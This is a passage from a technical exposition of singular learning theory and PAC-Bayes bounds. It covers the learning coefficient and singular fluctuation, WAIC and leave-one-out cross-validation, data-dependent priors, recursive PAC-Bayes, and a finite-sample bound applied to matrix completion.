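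The result also covers only the Bayes prediction. Murfet and colleagues point out that the single parameter that maximises the likelihood or the posterior also has an error of order 1/n, but in singular models the coefficient of 1/n is generally larger than λ. In the one-parameter model y = w³x + noise with true w = 0, the excess loss is w⁶/2 and λ = 1/6. Because w³ can take any real value, maximum likelihood estimates it like an ordinary regression slope, so the coefficient is ½, three times λ.

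### Four errors

The Bayes prediction and the Gibbs prediction, which uses one draw from the posterior, each have a test error and a training error. Each of these four errors is the prediction's log loss minus the log loss of the true distribution. The true distribution's log loss is its entropy for the test errors and its average loss on the training samples for the training errors.

The Gibbs errors are easiest to derive. Let t = nK(w) for a posterior draw w, so that n times its test error is t and n times its training error is t − √t ξ. In the coordinates that simplify K, the posterior density of t is proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ) when n is large. The function t^λ exp(−t + √t ξ) is zero at t = 0 and at infinity, so its derivative integrates to zero. Therefore

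λ − E[t] + ½ E[√t ξ] = 0,

and the two Gibbs errors add up to 2λ/n.

Their difference is E[√t ξ]/n. Watanabe shows, by integration by parts over the Gaussian process, that the average of E[√t ξ] over training sets equals the limit of the expected sum, over the training samples, of the posterior variance of each sample's log likelihood. By definition this limit is 2ν. The Bayes prediction then improves on the Gibbs prediction by ν/n in both test and training error, because averaging over parameters lowers the log loss by about half the posterior variance of the log likelihood. To leading order the expected errors are:

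| Prediction | Test error | Training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | λ/n | (λ − 2ν)/n | 2ν/n |
| Gibbs | (λ + ν)/n | (λ − ν)/n | 2ν/n |

So λ alone determines the excess loss of the Bayes prediction, and ν alone determines both gaps. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ = ν = d/2, so the parameter count d determines both λ and ν.

In the abx model ν is also ½, because the data inform the posterior only about the product ab. When the true product is zero, the posterior of ab approaches the normal distribution that a one-parameter regression would have. At n = 1000 the errors, in thousandths of a nat, are:

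| Error | abx, leading order | abx, numerical | Regular two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes test | 0.500 | 0.365 | 1.000 |
| Bayes training | −0.500 | −0.488 | −1.000 |
| Gibbs test | 1.000 | 0.791 | 2.000 |
| Gibbs training | 0 | −0.062 | 0 |

A negative training error means that the prediction fits the training samples better than the true distribution does.

The learning coefficient λ and the singular fluctuation ν differ in the model y = w³x + noise. With true w = 0, λ is 0.167, and numerical integration of the limiting posterior gives ν ≈ 0.278. At n = 1000, the Bayes generalisation error is about 0.00017 nats, and the gap between it and the training error is about 0.00056 nats. Neither coefficient can be calculated from the other without further information about the model.

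The coefficients also differ in a regular model that does not contain the true distribution. There λ is still d/2, but Watanabe gives ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of one sample's log likelihood and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss, both at w_0. In the earlier example, where the model assumed noise of variance 1 but the real variance was 4, λ = ½ and ν = 2, so the extra noise quadruples the gap without changing the leading term of the excess loss.

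### Why the posterior moves by ν/n

These formulas also give the posterior's expected movement for one fixed true distribution. The Bayes prediction's loss on a new sample is the fitted loss plus the movement. After the posterior has adapted, the sample is one of n + 1 training samples like any other, so the expected fitted loss is the expected Gibbs training loss with n + 1 samples. The entropy cancels, which leaves

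E[movement] = λ/n − (λ − ν)/(n + 1) + o(1/n) = ν/n + o(1/n).

The KL divergence in the other direction, from the old posterior to the new one, has the same leading term. It equals the Gibbs test loss minus the Bayes test loss, which is (λ + ν)/n − λ/n = ν/n to leading order. The two divergences add up to 2ν/n, which is the generalisation gap. At every n, their expected sum exactly equals the expected Gibbs test loss with n samples minus the expected Gibbs training loss with n + 1. The gap therefore measures how strongly the posterior responds to one sample, which is also what algorithmic stability measures.

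In the earlier example with misspecified noise, the movement was about four times the excess loss because ν/λ = 4. In the w³ model with true w = 0, ν/λ is about 1.67.

If the true parameter is drawn from the prior, however, expected movement and expected Bayes generalisation error are exactly equal. The two results are compatible because true parameters with λ ≠ ν are exceptional. In the w³ model, every nonzero true w is regular, with λ = ν = ½, and w = 0 has prior probability zero. In the abx model, a and b are almost surely both nonzero, and the model then behaves like a regression with one parameter, the product ab. More generally, if the predictions near a typical true parameter depend smoothly on r combinations of the parameters, both coefficients equal r/2.

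At any finite n, the differences between movement and excess loss also partly cancel across truths. In the w³ model, zero and truths very close to it have more movement than excess loss, so other truths must have less. For a network trained on one data set, small posterior movement indicates a small gap, but it indicates a small excess loss only if λ and ν are comparable.

### WAIC and cross-validation

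To use λ/n one would have to know λ, which depends on the unknown truth. The gap is easier to estimate, because the posterior variances that define ν come from the training samples. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds them to the Bayes training loss:

WAIC = Bayes training loss + (1/n) Σ_i Var[log p(Z_i|w)],

where the variance is over the posterior. The sum has expectation close to 2ν, so the added term supplies the missing gap, and the expected WAIC equals the expected Bayes test loss up to o(1/n). In the reduced-rank experiment, WAIC averaged 9 to 12% below the measured errors.

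Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same loss by removing one training sample at a time, predicting it from the other n − 1, and averaging the losses. Its expectation is exactly the expected Bayes test loss with n − 1 samples. It requires only one posterior, because removing a sample divides the posterior weight of each w by p(Z_i|w):

leave-one-out loss = (1/n) Σ_i log E[1/p(Z_i|w)].

Watanabe proved in 2010 that WAIC and the leave-one-out loss differ by a term of order 1/n², even in singular models. Both depend on how the posterior average of p(Z_i|w)^α varies with α. The training loss uses α = 1 and the leave-one-out loss uses α = −1. When expanded around α = 0, the formulas for WAIC and the leave-one-out loss agree through the third-order terms. They can be close even in small samples. For the coin that landed heads three times, the training loss is 0.2996, and both WAIC and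 the leave-one-out loss are 0.3344.

Neither score shows whether a particular training set was a lucky one. The same paper proves that, in each training set,

Bayes generalisation error + cross-validation error = 2λ/n + o_p(1/n),

where the cross-validation error is the leave-one-out loss minus the average loss of w_0 on the same samples. The right side is not random to leading order. If an unusual sample makes the test error higher than λ/n, it therefore makes the cross-validation error lower by the same amount. Both have the right average but deviate from it in opposite directions.

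Watanabe notes that the average of 1/p(Z_i|w), which is used to compute the cross-validation score, can be numerically unstable when one sample has a large influence on the posterior. In regression, WAIC and cross-validation both require the outputs to be independent given the inputs, and cross-validation also requires the inputs to be independent. However, WAIC relies on n being large. An older score, the deviance information criterion, evaluates the model at the posterior mean of the parameters, which in singular models may not be close to any good parameter. If the true function in the abx model is 0.5x, the posterior is symmetric between (a, b) and (−a, −b), so its mean is (0, 0), which predicts zero for every input.

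### Is ν a specific heat?

The volume V(ε) gives λ a geometric meaning, but the geometric meaning of ν is still unknown, according to *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024). *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) proposes a physical interpretation of ν. A system's specific heat is the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature, and it is proportional to the variance of the energy. Plummer treats the total training loss as the energy and identifies ν with half the posterior variance of that loss at β = 1.

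The analogy between loss and energy is sound, but identifying specific heat with ν is wrong because it replaces the variance of a sum with the sum of the variances, omitting the covariances between the samples' log likelihoods. In a regular model that contains the truth, the summed variances tend to d, while the variance of the total log likelihood tends to d/2. Watanabe's 2010 formulas imply that in general the variance of the total tends to λ + ν′(1), where ν′ is the derivative of ν with respect to β. If ν does not depend on temperature, specific heat corresponds to λ.

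The error does not affect Plummer's experiments, because they estimate ν from the summed variances. With 200 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, the estimate fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2 and closely followed the posterior variance of the share of points assigned to one component. This supports the view that ν reflects posterior uncertainty that affects predictions, whether or not it is a specific heat.

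Murfet and colleagues describe λ as roughly the rise in average total training loss per unit of temperature. At temperature log n (β = 1/log n), the average total loss therefore exceeds the loss at the optimum by about λ log n, the same leading term as in the free energy. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) uses this average to estimate the free energy without knowing λ or the true distribution. Estimates of λ for neural networks rely on the same relation.

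## PAC-Bayes bounds with priors learned from part of the data

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for a finite training set, whereas the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation describe average errors as the number of samples goes to infinity. The bounds put an upper limit on the expected loss of a distribution over parameters, with high probability over the draw of the training set. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s. They include a penalty, the KL divergence of the learned distribution from a prior. If the prior comes from k of the n samples, the divergence measures how far the other n − k samples move the learned distribution. Under log loss, the best achievable penalty is then a difference of two free energies.

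### The linear bound

Let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Fix an inverse temperature β between 0 and 2, a failure probability δ, and a prior P that does not depend on the training set. Write L(Q) and L_n(Q) for the expected loss and the training loss averaged over draws from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ [L_n(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (βn)] / (1 − β/2).

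This is the linear PAC-Bayes bound in a form Banerjee and Montúfar derive. Q may depend on the data in any way. Researchers call Q the posterior even when it was not computed with Bayes' rule.

The proof starts from the identity that made the free energy a minimum. With any function f(w) in place of minus the total loss, the identity implies

E_Q[f(w)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp f(w)].

This step, called the change of measure, replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not.

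Now choose f(w) = βn[M(w) − L_n(w)], where M(w) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βℓ(w, Z))]. The samples are independent, so for a fixed w the average of exp(−βnL_n(w)) over training sets is exp(−βnM(w)), and the average of exp f(w) is exactly 1. It is still 1 after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp f(w)] exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. In all other cases,

βn[M(Q) − L_n(Q)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)

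for every Q at once, where M(Q) is the average of M over Q. For losses between 0 and 1, M(w) is at least (1 − β/2)L(w), and the bound follows. Hoeffding's inequality gives M(w) ≥ L(w) − β/8 instead, which leads to a bound on the gap:

L(Q) − L_n(Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (βn) + β/8.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) credits this version to Olivier Catoni. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two classifiers and 500 samples. One classifier makes no mistakes on the samples and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each probability ½. At β = 0.2, the Gibbs posterior puts nearly all its weight on the perfect classifier. With δ = 0.05, the posterior's error is then at most 0.062, of which 0.007 comes from the divergence, 0.030 from log(1/δ) and 0.025 from β/8.

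For a fixed β, the Gibbs posterior minimises both bounds, because both contain βnL_n(Q) + KL(Q‖P). The minimum of that sum is the free energy at inverse temperature β. When the loss is bounded, a low free energy therefore guarantees a low expected loss.

The choice of β matters if the training loss is well above zero. Let C = (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/n. The best β turns the linear bound into L_n + C + √(2L_nC + C²). With C = 0.013, the bound is 0.026 for a training loss of zero and 0.166 for a training loss of 0.1, so the same C adds 2.6 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. Since β may not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound, one tries several values and divides δ among them, which loosens the bound only slightly.

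Bounds on the excess loss can avoid the square root. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) uses a Bernstein condition, which requires the average squared difference between the losses of w and the best parameter w_0 to be at most a constant times (L(w) − L(w_0))^a, for some a between 0 and 1. The penalty is then of order (KL/n)^(1/(2−a)). Every bounded loss satisfies the condition with a = 0, which gives the square root. Bounded squared error satisfies it with a = 1, which gives KL/n. The case a = 1 closely resembles the variance condition that singular learning theory needs when the model does not contain the true distribution.

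### Which samples the prior may use

If the prior could depend on the whole training set, one could set both P and Q to the single network that memorised random labels on CIFAR-10. The divergence and the training error would then both be zero. With 50,000 samples, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound would be 0.012%, but the network's actual test error is 90.22%.

The proof fails where it averages over training sets before averaging over P, because that order is valid only if P is the same for every training set. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) shows that the rest of the argument holds without a fixed prior, a bounded loss or i.i.d. samples. Those three assumptions are used only to bound the average of exp f(w). For some priors that use all the data, that paper and *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (Maurer, 2024) bound this average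 through algorithmic stability instead.

A simpler solution is to split the data. Let S_k be the first k samples and build the prior P(S_k) from them. Given S_k, the other n − k samples are still i.i.d. and independent of the prior, so the linear bound applies to them:

L(Q) ≤ [L_rest(Q) + (KL(Q‖P(S_k)) + log(1/δ)) / (β(n − k))] / (1 − β/2).

Here L_rest is the average loss on the last n − k samples. The training loss and the divisor both exclude S_k, but the bound holds for every Q, including one trained on all n samples. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed this approach in 2007.

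### The free-energy difference

Take the log loss at β = 1 and use the Bayes posterior p(w|S_k) as the prior. The sum of total loss and divergence on the remaining samples has the minimum

min_Q { (n − k)L_rest(Q) + KL(Q‖p(·|S_k)) } = −log ∫ p(w|S_k) p(Z_{k+1}|w) ⋯ p(Z_n|w) dw = F_n − F_k.

The minimising Q is the posterior on all n samples. The right side is the total log loss of predicting each of the last n − k samples from all those before it. Lotfi and colleagues study this score as a way to choose models.

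By the asymptotic formula for the Bayes generalisation error, the expected excess loss of those predictions is about λ/k + λ/(k + 1) + … + λ/(n − 1). Hence

E[F_n − F_k] ≈ (n − k)L(w_0) + λ log(n/k).

With a fixed prior, the second term would be λ log n. If k is a fixed fraction of n, the second term stays constant as n grows, so learning the prior from half the data, for example, removes the logarithm.

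The term λ log(n/k) is not the divergence alone. The full posterior fits its training samples with an expected excess loss of (λ − ν)/n each, so the divergence makes up the difference:

E[KL(p(·|S)‖p(·|S_k))] ≈ λ log(n/k) − (1 − k/n)(λ − ν).

λ dominates the divergence when the prior uses little of the data, but the formula reduces to ν/n, the one-sample movement found earlier, when the prior uses all but one sample. The coefficient that governs movement therefore depends on how much data arrives at once. In the model y = w³x + noise with true w = 0, λ is 0.167 and ν is about 0.278. Going from half the data to all of it gives a divergence of 0.171 nats, and a better fit to the new samples offsets 0.056 nats of this, for a net total of 0.116 nats.

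The identity holds for any data, but a guarantee about new data needs more, because log loss is unbounded. One option is to cap it. If every log loss is at most B nats, the same proof at β = 1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(posterior) ≤ B/(1 − e^(−B)) × [F_n − F_k + log(1/δ)] / (n − k).

The factor in front is 2.6 for B = 2.3 and 10 for B = 10. It also multiplies the loss that remains at the best parameter, so the bound may be far above the true loss of a good but noisy model. Mixing a network's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution caps its loss.

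The other option is to restrict the tails of the loss. Banerjee and Montúfar show that if the loss at every parameter w is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ², then L(w) ≤ M(w) + βσ²/2. At β = 1 the last term is σ²/2, which does not shrink with more data. If β shrinks like 1/√n, this term goes to zero as n grows, but the divergence term then falls only as 1/√n.

Applying the argument to the excess log loss does not help at β = 1 either, because the resulting inequality contains no information about w. If q is the true distribution, −log E_q[p(Z|w)/q(Z)] replaces M(w). This quantity is zero whenever p(·|w) has the same support as q, because the probabilities p(z|w) sum to one. A useful version needs β below 1, whereas the free-energy identity for the Bayes posterior holds at β = 1.

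### How much data to give the prior

A larger k improves the prior but leaves fewer samples for evaluating the bound. The table uses λ = 5, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05. It omits the bounded terms of the free energy and the factor in front. Both parts are in nats per evaluated sample.

| Samples for the prior | Complexity, λ log(n/k)/(n − k) | Confidence, log(1/δ)/(n − k) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed prior, λ log n) | 0.0345 | 0.0030 | 0.0375 |
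| 100 | 0.0128 | 0.0033 | 0.0161 |
| 400 | 0.0076 | 0.0050 | 0.0126 |
| 500 | 0.0069 | 0.0060 | 0.0129 |
| 900 | 0.0053 | 0.0300 | 0.0352 |

The complexity per evaluated sample falls towards λ/n = 0.005, the Bayes generalisation error at n samples. The confidence term grows without limit as fewer samples remain for evaluation. The sum of the two terms is smallest near k = 400 and changes little between 300 and 500. A prior learned from 900 samples is hardly better than a fixed one.

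### Oracle priors

The Bayes posterior on k samples is a convenient prior, but other priors may be closer to what the algorithm will learn. In 2003 Langford and Blum proposed choosing the prior that minimises the expected bound. Among fixed priors, this is the oracle prior P_W, and the expected divergence of the learned posterior from it is I(W;S).

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, extend this to priors that depend on a subset. Given S_k, the best prior is the average learned distribution over all possible values of the remaining samples, and its expected divergence is I(W; S | S_k). Like P_W, this prior depends on the unknown data distribution, so comparing the two shows what data can add to perfect knowledge of it. In the notation used here, the oracle prior given S_k has an expected bound at least as good as that of the fixed oracle prior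 exactly when

I(W;S)/n − I(W; S | S_k)/(n − k) ≥ β E[L_rest(W) − L_n(W)] + k log(1/δ) / (n(n − k)).

The left side is the information saved per evaluated sample. The right side contains the increase in training loss from leaving out S_k and the penalty for having fewer samples.

A learner that ignores the order of its samples can never meet this condition. The chain rule writes I(W;S) as a sum of terms I(W; Z_i | Z_1, …, Z_{i−1}). Because the samples are independent, each term equals the information that Z_i shares with W and the earlier samples together. Replacing Z_i with Z_{i+1} leaves this value unchanged, because the learner ignores order. Adding Z_i to W and the earlier samples can only increase it, and gives the next term of the sum. The terms therefore never decrease, so the average of the last n − k is at least the average of all n, and the left side of the condition is zero or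 negative. The right side is positive, because its first term is zero for such a learner and its other term is positive. The same argument, averaged over random orders, shows that a random subset does not reduce the information per sample for any learner.

The steps in parameter information, by contrast, never grow, because each sample makes the next more predictable. When the data distribution is fixed, earlier samples carry no information about the next one, but they help reveal how it affects W.

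This seems to contradict the gain from splitting in the table above, but that table starts from an ordinary Bayesian prior. For any fixed prior P,

E[KL(P_{W|S}‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(P_W‖P).

The last term is the increase from not using the oracle prior, and learning the prior from some of the samples can greatly reduce it. Suppose the data are normal with true mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayesian prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner returns the Bayes posterior after 1,000 samples.

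| PAC-Bayes prior | Expected KL (nats) | Per evaluated sample (thousandths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian prior | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Posterior on the first 500 | 0.346 | 0.69 |
| Fixed oracle prior | 0.346 | 0.35 |
| Oracle prior given the first 500 | 0.203 | 0.41 |

Splitting improves the Bayesian prior more than fourfold and makes the oracle prior slightly worse. It also helps priors from restricted families. A Gaussian P, for instance, may fit P_W badly when different training sets lead to distant solutions. After k samples, the solutions that remain likely may be close enough together for one Gaussian to cover them, so splitting can help even when the learner ignores the order of the samples.

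A learner that depends on the order of its samples can also benefit from a prior learned from part of the data when the choice of prior is unrestricted. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a linear classifier on inputs that have a few informative coordinates and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise. Training passes once through 100 samples, adding the t-th labelled input to the weights with step size 1/t, and then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. Early samples have the most influence because the steps shrink. The first sample accounts for 61% of the variance in the weights caused by noise in the data, and the first 24 account for 98%. With the best fixed prior, the expected bound is at least about 1.1, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With the best prior that can depend on the first 24 samples, the expected bound is at most about 0.15.

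For some learning problems, no fixed prior gives a useful PAC-Bayes bound. Grünwald and colleagues cite a result of Livni and Moran that shows this for a class of classifiers with finite VC dimension. For any learner, there is a data distribution that some classifier in the class fits perfectly, but on which either the learner's loss exceeds ¼ or its divergence from every fixed prior is arbitrarily large. Grünwald and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each of the n training samples with a fresh one and using a prior that depends on the pairs but not on which member of each pair the learner used. For a suitable learner that minimises training error in a class of VC dimension d, the divergence is then at most d log(2n).

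### Priors from the start of training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also processes its samples in order, so Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether the beginning of training predicts the end. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which each have 60,000 training images. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,080 parameters, and a fully connected network with 837,610.

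Each experiment had two training runs. The base run used all the data and stopped at a chosen training error. The prefix run used only the first fraction α of the data, started from the same initial weights and processed those samples in the same order, so the runs were identical until the base run reached data that the prefix run lacked. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the prefix weights, and Q was a Gaussian of equal variance centred on the base weights. The divergence between them is the squared distance between the two weight vectors divided by twice the variance, so it measures how far the remaining data moved the weights.

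In all three combinations of network and data set, the best bound came from a prior that used some of the data. The lowest bound on MNIST was about 11% error at 95% confidence. The previous best was 46%, from Zhou and colleagues in 2019. The bound applied to networks with Gaussian noise on their weights, not to the trained network. It was looser when the base run stopped at a lower training error, apparently because the last part of the optimisation moved the weights in ways that the prefix run did not predict.

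To approximate the oracle prior, they also continued the prefix run on data not used in the base run. At α = 0.4, the extra data no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights than the prefix data alone did.

The bounds were much tighter when they trained Q to minimise the bound. For the fully connected network on MNIST, a prior centred on the random initial weights gave 11.6% test error and a bound of 30.3%. A prior learned from 70% of the data gave 2.2% test error and a bound of 3.1%. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce the 2.3% bound that an earlier paper by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári had reported without a data-dependent prior. On CIFAR-10, a network with 269,722 parameters reached about 20% error with a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training without data augmentation reached 16% error.

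### A test-set bound in disguise?

One objection to these results is that the prior alone already gives an ordinary test-set bound. Setting Q = P(S_k) in the linear bound makes the KL divergence zero, and the bound then applies to a model that never trained on the evaluated samples. Further training tightens this bound only if it reduces the loss on those samples by more than KL/(β(n − k)).

If ν = 5 in the example with λ = 5, a draw from the posterior on k samples has an expected excess loss of (λ + ν)/k. Adding the confidence term gives 0.0260 for k = 500 and 0.0411 for k = 900, compared with 0.0129 and 0.0352 for the free-energy difference. The further training halves the total when k is 500 but reduces it by only a seventh when k is 900. Dziugaite and colleagues got their best results from minimising the bound at α near 0.9, where most of the guarantee comes from testing a model that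 is already good.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked fourteen published results by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues that used priors trained on part of the data. In all but one, a plain test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. They add that a tight PAC-Bayes bound usually requires a prior with very small variance, which keeps Q close to the prior.

Dziugaite and colleagues accept that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and test on the small remainder. But they argue that a test set only certifies that a model generalises, while a data-dependent prior relates the error of a model trained on all the data to how predictable its weights are from the part used to learn the prior. One can study this predictability as a property of the algorithm and the data. This is a fair defence of the divergence term, but the bound is small only if the prior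 also has low loss on samples it has not seen, and the paper measures this loss without explaining it.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that, for a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best value that any Q can attain depends only on how the training loss is distributed under the prior. The same is true of the free energy, since F_n = −log E_φ[exp(−nL_n(w))]. To guarantee 1.5% error from 60,000 samples with Catoni's bound, the prior must put a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. By comparison, a model that guesses each MNIST label at random has a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of reaching that training error. The probability that the prior puts on good predictors is a finite-sample analogue of the volume V(ε) that defines λ, and its size still needs an explanation.

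Another weakness of splitting is that the bound ignores how much data went into the prior. A prior trained on ten samples and one trained on ten thousand get the same divisor, n − k. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compare this to a leaking pipeline. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, repair the leak by writing the loss as

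L(Q) = [L(Q) − γL(P)] + γL(P),

where P is the prior learned from the first part of the data and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The last term concerns only P, which is itself a learned distribution relative to some fixed starting prior. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on L(P) may therefore use all n samples. The bracket needs samples that P has not seen, but it varies less from sample to sample than the loss does, and an inequality that takes the variance into account gives a tighter bound on it. Splitting the first part again and repeating the step gives a chain of priors.

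The comparison used 60,000 training images, with γ = ½. The methods with a single learned prior used half the data to learn it. The eight-step chain started with 469 images and roughly doubled the number until the last step used 30,000.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
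| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with excess loss relative to one reference model | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, two steps | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, eight steps | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

Eight steps gave the lowest errors and bounds. But all the errors are high for these data sets, and Dziugaite and colleagues had already reached a 3.1% bound on MNIST with a single split. The table therefore shows only that recursion helps within one training set-up.

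The recursive bound is also looser than a test-set bound. Before the eighth step, the chain had used 30,000 of the MNIST images and reached a test error of 9.9%. Testing that model on the other 30,000 with Hoeffding's inequality would add about 0.7 points at 95% confidence, giving a bound of roughly 10.6%, compared with 15.8% for the recursive bound. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

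## A finite-sample bound that contains the learning coefficient

Wang and Yang prove a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the learning coefficient λ. For a finite training set of size n, it bounds the excess loss of a Gibbs posterior with high probability, and its penalty includes λ log n.

### The condition on the loss

Let D = ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(w_0, Z) be the difference between the losses of w and of the best parameter w_0 on one sample. Its mean is the excess loss K(w). The theorem requires constants b and c such that, for every w and every s between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

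E[exp(s(D − K(w)))] ≤ exp(s² c K(w)/2).

For small s, this means that the variance of D is at most cK(w), which is the Bernstein condition in its strongest form. For larger s, it also limits the tails of D. It allows unbounded losses, but not squared loss with heavy-tailed noise.

Ties between different predictors also violate the condition. If K(w) = 0, the condition forces D to be zero on almost every sample, so all optimal parameters must have the same loss almost everywhere. Suppose two classifiers disagree only on pictures whose labels are fair coin flips. They have the same expected 0–1 loss but make mistakes on different samples, so the condition fails.

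Wang and Yang verify the condition for squared loss, with c = 32B² + 4σ², when the true regression function and all predictions lie between −B and B and the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ². For logistic loss, they verify it only for predictors close to the best one, but the proof requires it for every parameter the prior allows, because the Gibbs posterior can put weight on any of them. This gap looks repairable if all log odds lie between −B and B. The logistic loss then has a curvature of at least e^B/(1 + e^B)², so the condition holds everywhere, though with a c of about 4e^B.

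### The theorem and its proof

Let G be the Gibbs posterior at an inverse temperature β below both 2/c and 1/(2b). With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_G[K(w)] ≤ 2/(βn(1 − βc/2)) × [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C],

where C does not depend on n. For squared loss the factor in front is smallest at β = 1/c, where it equals 4c/n.

The proof first bounds the expected loss by the training loss. Write K_n(w) for the training loss of w minus that of w_0. Setting s = −β in the condition, and then changing the measure as in the linear PAC-Bayes bound, gives

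(1 − βc/2) βn E_G[K] ≤ βn E_G[K_n] + KL(G‖φ) + log(2/δ).

The Gibbs posterior minimises the sum of the two terms before the logarithm, so the inequality still holds if any other distribution Q replaces G on the right-hand side.

Setting s = +β gives a bound in the opposite direction, from training loss to expected loss, for any Q chosen without the data:

βn E_Q[K_n] ≤ (1 + βc/2) βn E_Q[K] + KL(Q‖φ) + log(2/δ).

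Each inequality fails with probability at most δ/2. Together they bound E_G[K] by a quantity that contains only expected losses. It remains to choose Q. By the same identity that made the free energy a minimum, the best choice is proportional to φ(w) exp(−tK(w)), with t = (1 + βc/2)βn/2. The right side then becomes 2A(t) + 2 log(2/δ), where

A(t) = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−tK(w)) dw.

Applying the volume argument to this integral gives λ log t − (m − 1) log log t plus a bounded term. Since t is proportional to n, the theorem follows.

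In the asymptotic theory, the free energy has a random remainder because the training loss fluctuates around the expected loss. Controlling that remainder requires an argument that covers all nearly optimal parameters at once. Wang and Yang replace the training loss with the expected loss before using any geometry, so A(t) contains no randomness. This replacement adds the term log(2/δ) to the bound and makes the factor in front larger. A(t) still has a bounded remainder, which goes into C, so we can get a number from the bound only if we can calculate C or A(t) itself.

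*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) had already proved part of this. For log loss at β = 1, if the model contains the truth, the expected free energy is at most A(n) plus n times the entropy, at every n. The expected Bayes generalisation errors after 0, 1, …, n − 1 samples therefore add up to at most A(n). This result requires no Bernstein condition and has no factor 4c, but it holds only on average over training sets and bounds the sum of the errors instead of the latest one. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) also derives non-asymptotic bounds on the marginal likelihood, and shows that a variational approximation with independent parameters recovers λ once the model is in coordinates where K is a product of powers.

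### Matrix completion

Wang and Yang calculate λ exactly for matrix completion, in which a learner sees noisy values of randomly chosen entries of a d_1 × d_2 matrix and estimates the whole matrix. In a recommender system, the rows might be users and the columns item categories. The learner models the matrix as a product UV, where U has H columns and V has H rows. The true matrix has a lower rank r. Under squared loss, K is the average squared error per entry.

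Take d_1 = 1000, d_2 = 20, H = 10 and r = 2. For a matrix this elongated,

λ = (Hd_2 − Hr + d_1r)/2 = 1090, with m = 1.

Half the parameter count is 5100. The same λ can be written as

r(d_1 + d_2 − r)/2 + (H − r)(d_2 − r)/2 = 1018 + 72.

A model with the true rank would have λ = 1018, so the eight unnecessary components add only 72. Each of them pairs a column of U, which has 1000 entries, with a row of V, which has 20. A component cancels if the short row is nearly zero, whatever values the long column takes.

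The formula in the theorem has a sign error when H is at least r + |d_1 − d_2| and H + d_1 + d_2 + r is odd. It subtracts ((H − d_1 + d_2 − r)² + 1)/8, but the steps of the proof lead to ((H − d_1 + d_2 − r)² − 1)/8. In the smallest case, d_1 = d_2 = H = 1 and r = 0, the model is the product ab, whose λ is ½. The corrected formula gives this value, while the printed one gives ¼.

### The size of the constant

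The theorem for matrix completion gives C as of order H²(d_1 + d_2) times a logarithm. In the example, H²(d_1 + d_2) is 102,000 before the logarithm. Even if C were only 102,000, λ log n would not exceed it until n passed 10⁴⁰. The end of the proof has an explicit constant, and its largest term is

9(H − r + 2)²(d_1 + d_2 − r) log(2rd_1d_2) ≈ 10.3 million.

With this value, λ log n dominates only beyond about 10⁴¹²¹ samples.

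For B = σ = 1, no squared error can exceed 4, and the factor in front is 144/n. With C at 10.3 million, the bound falls below 4 at about 373 million samples, or nearly 19,000 observations of each entry. Averaging the observations of each entry would then give a squared error of about 0.00005. Even without C, the bound would stay above 4 until about 516,000 samples.

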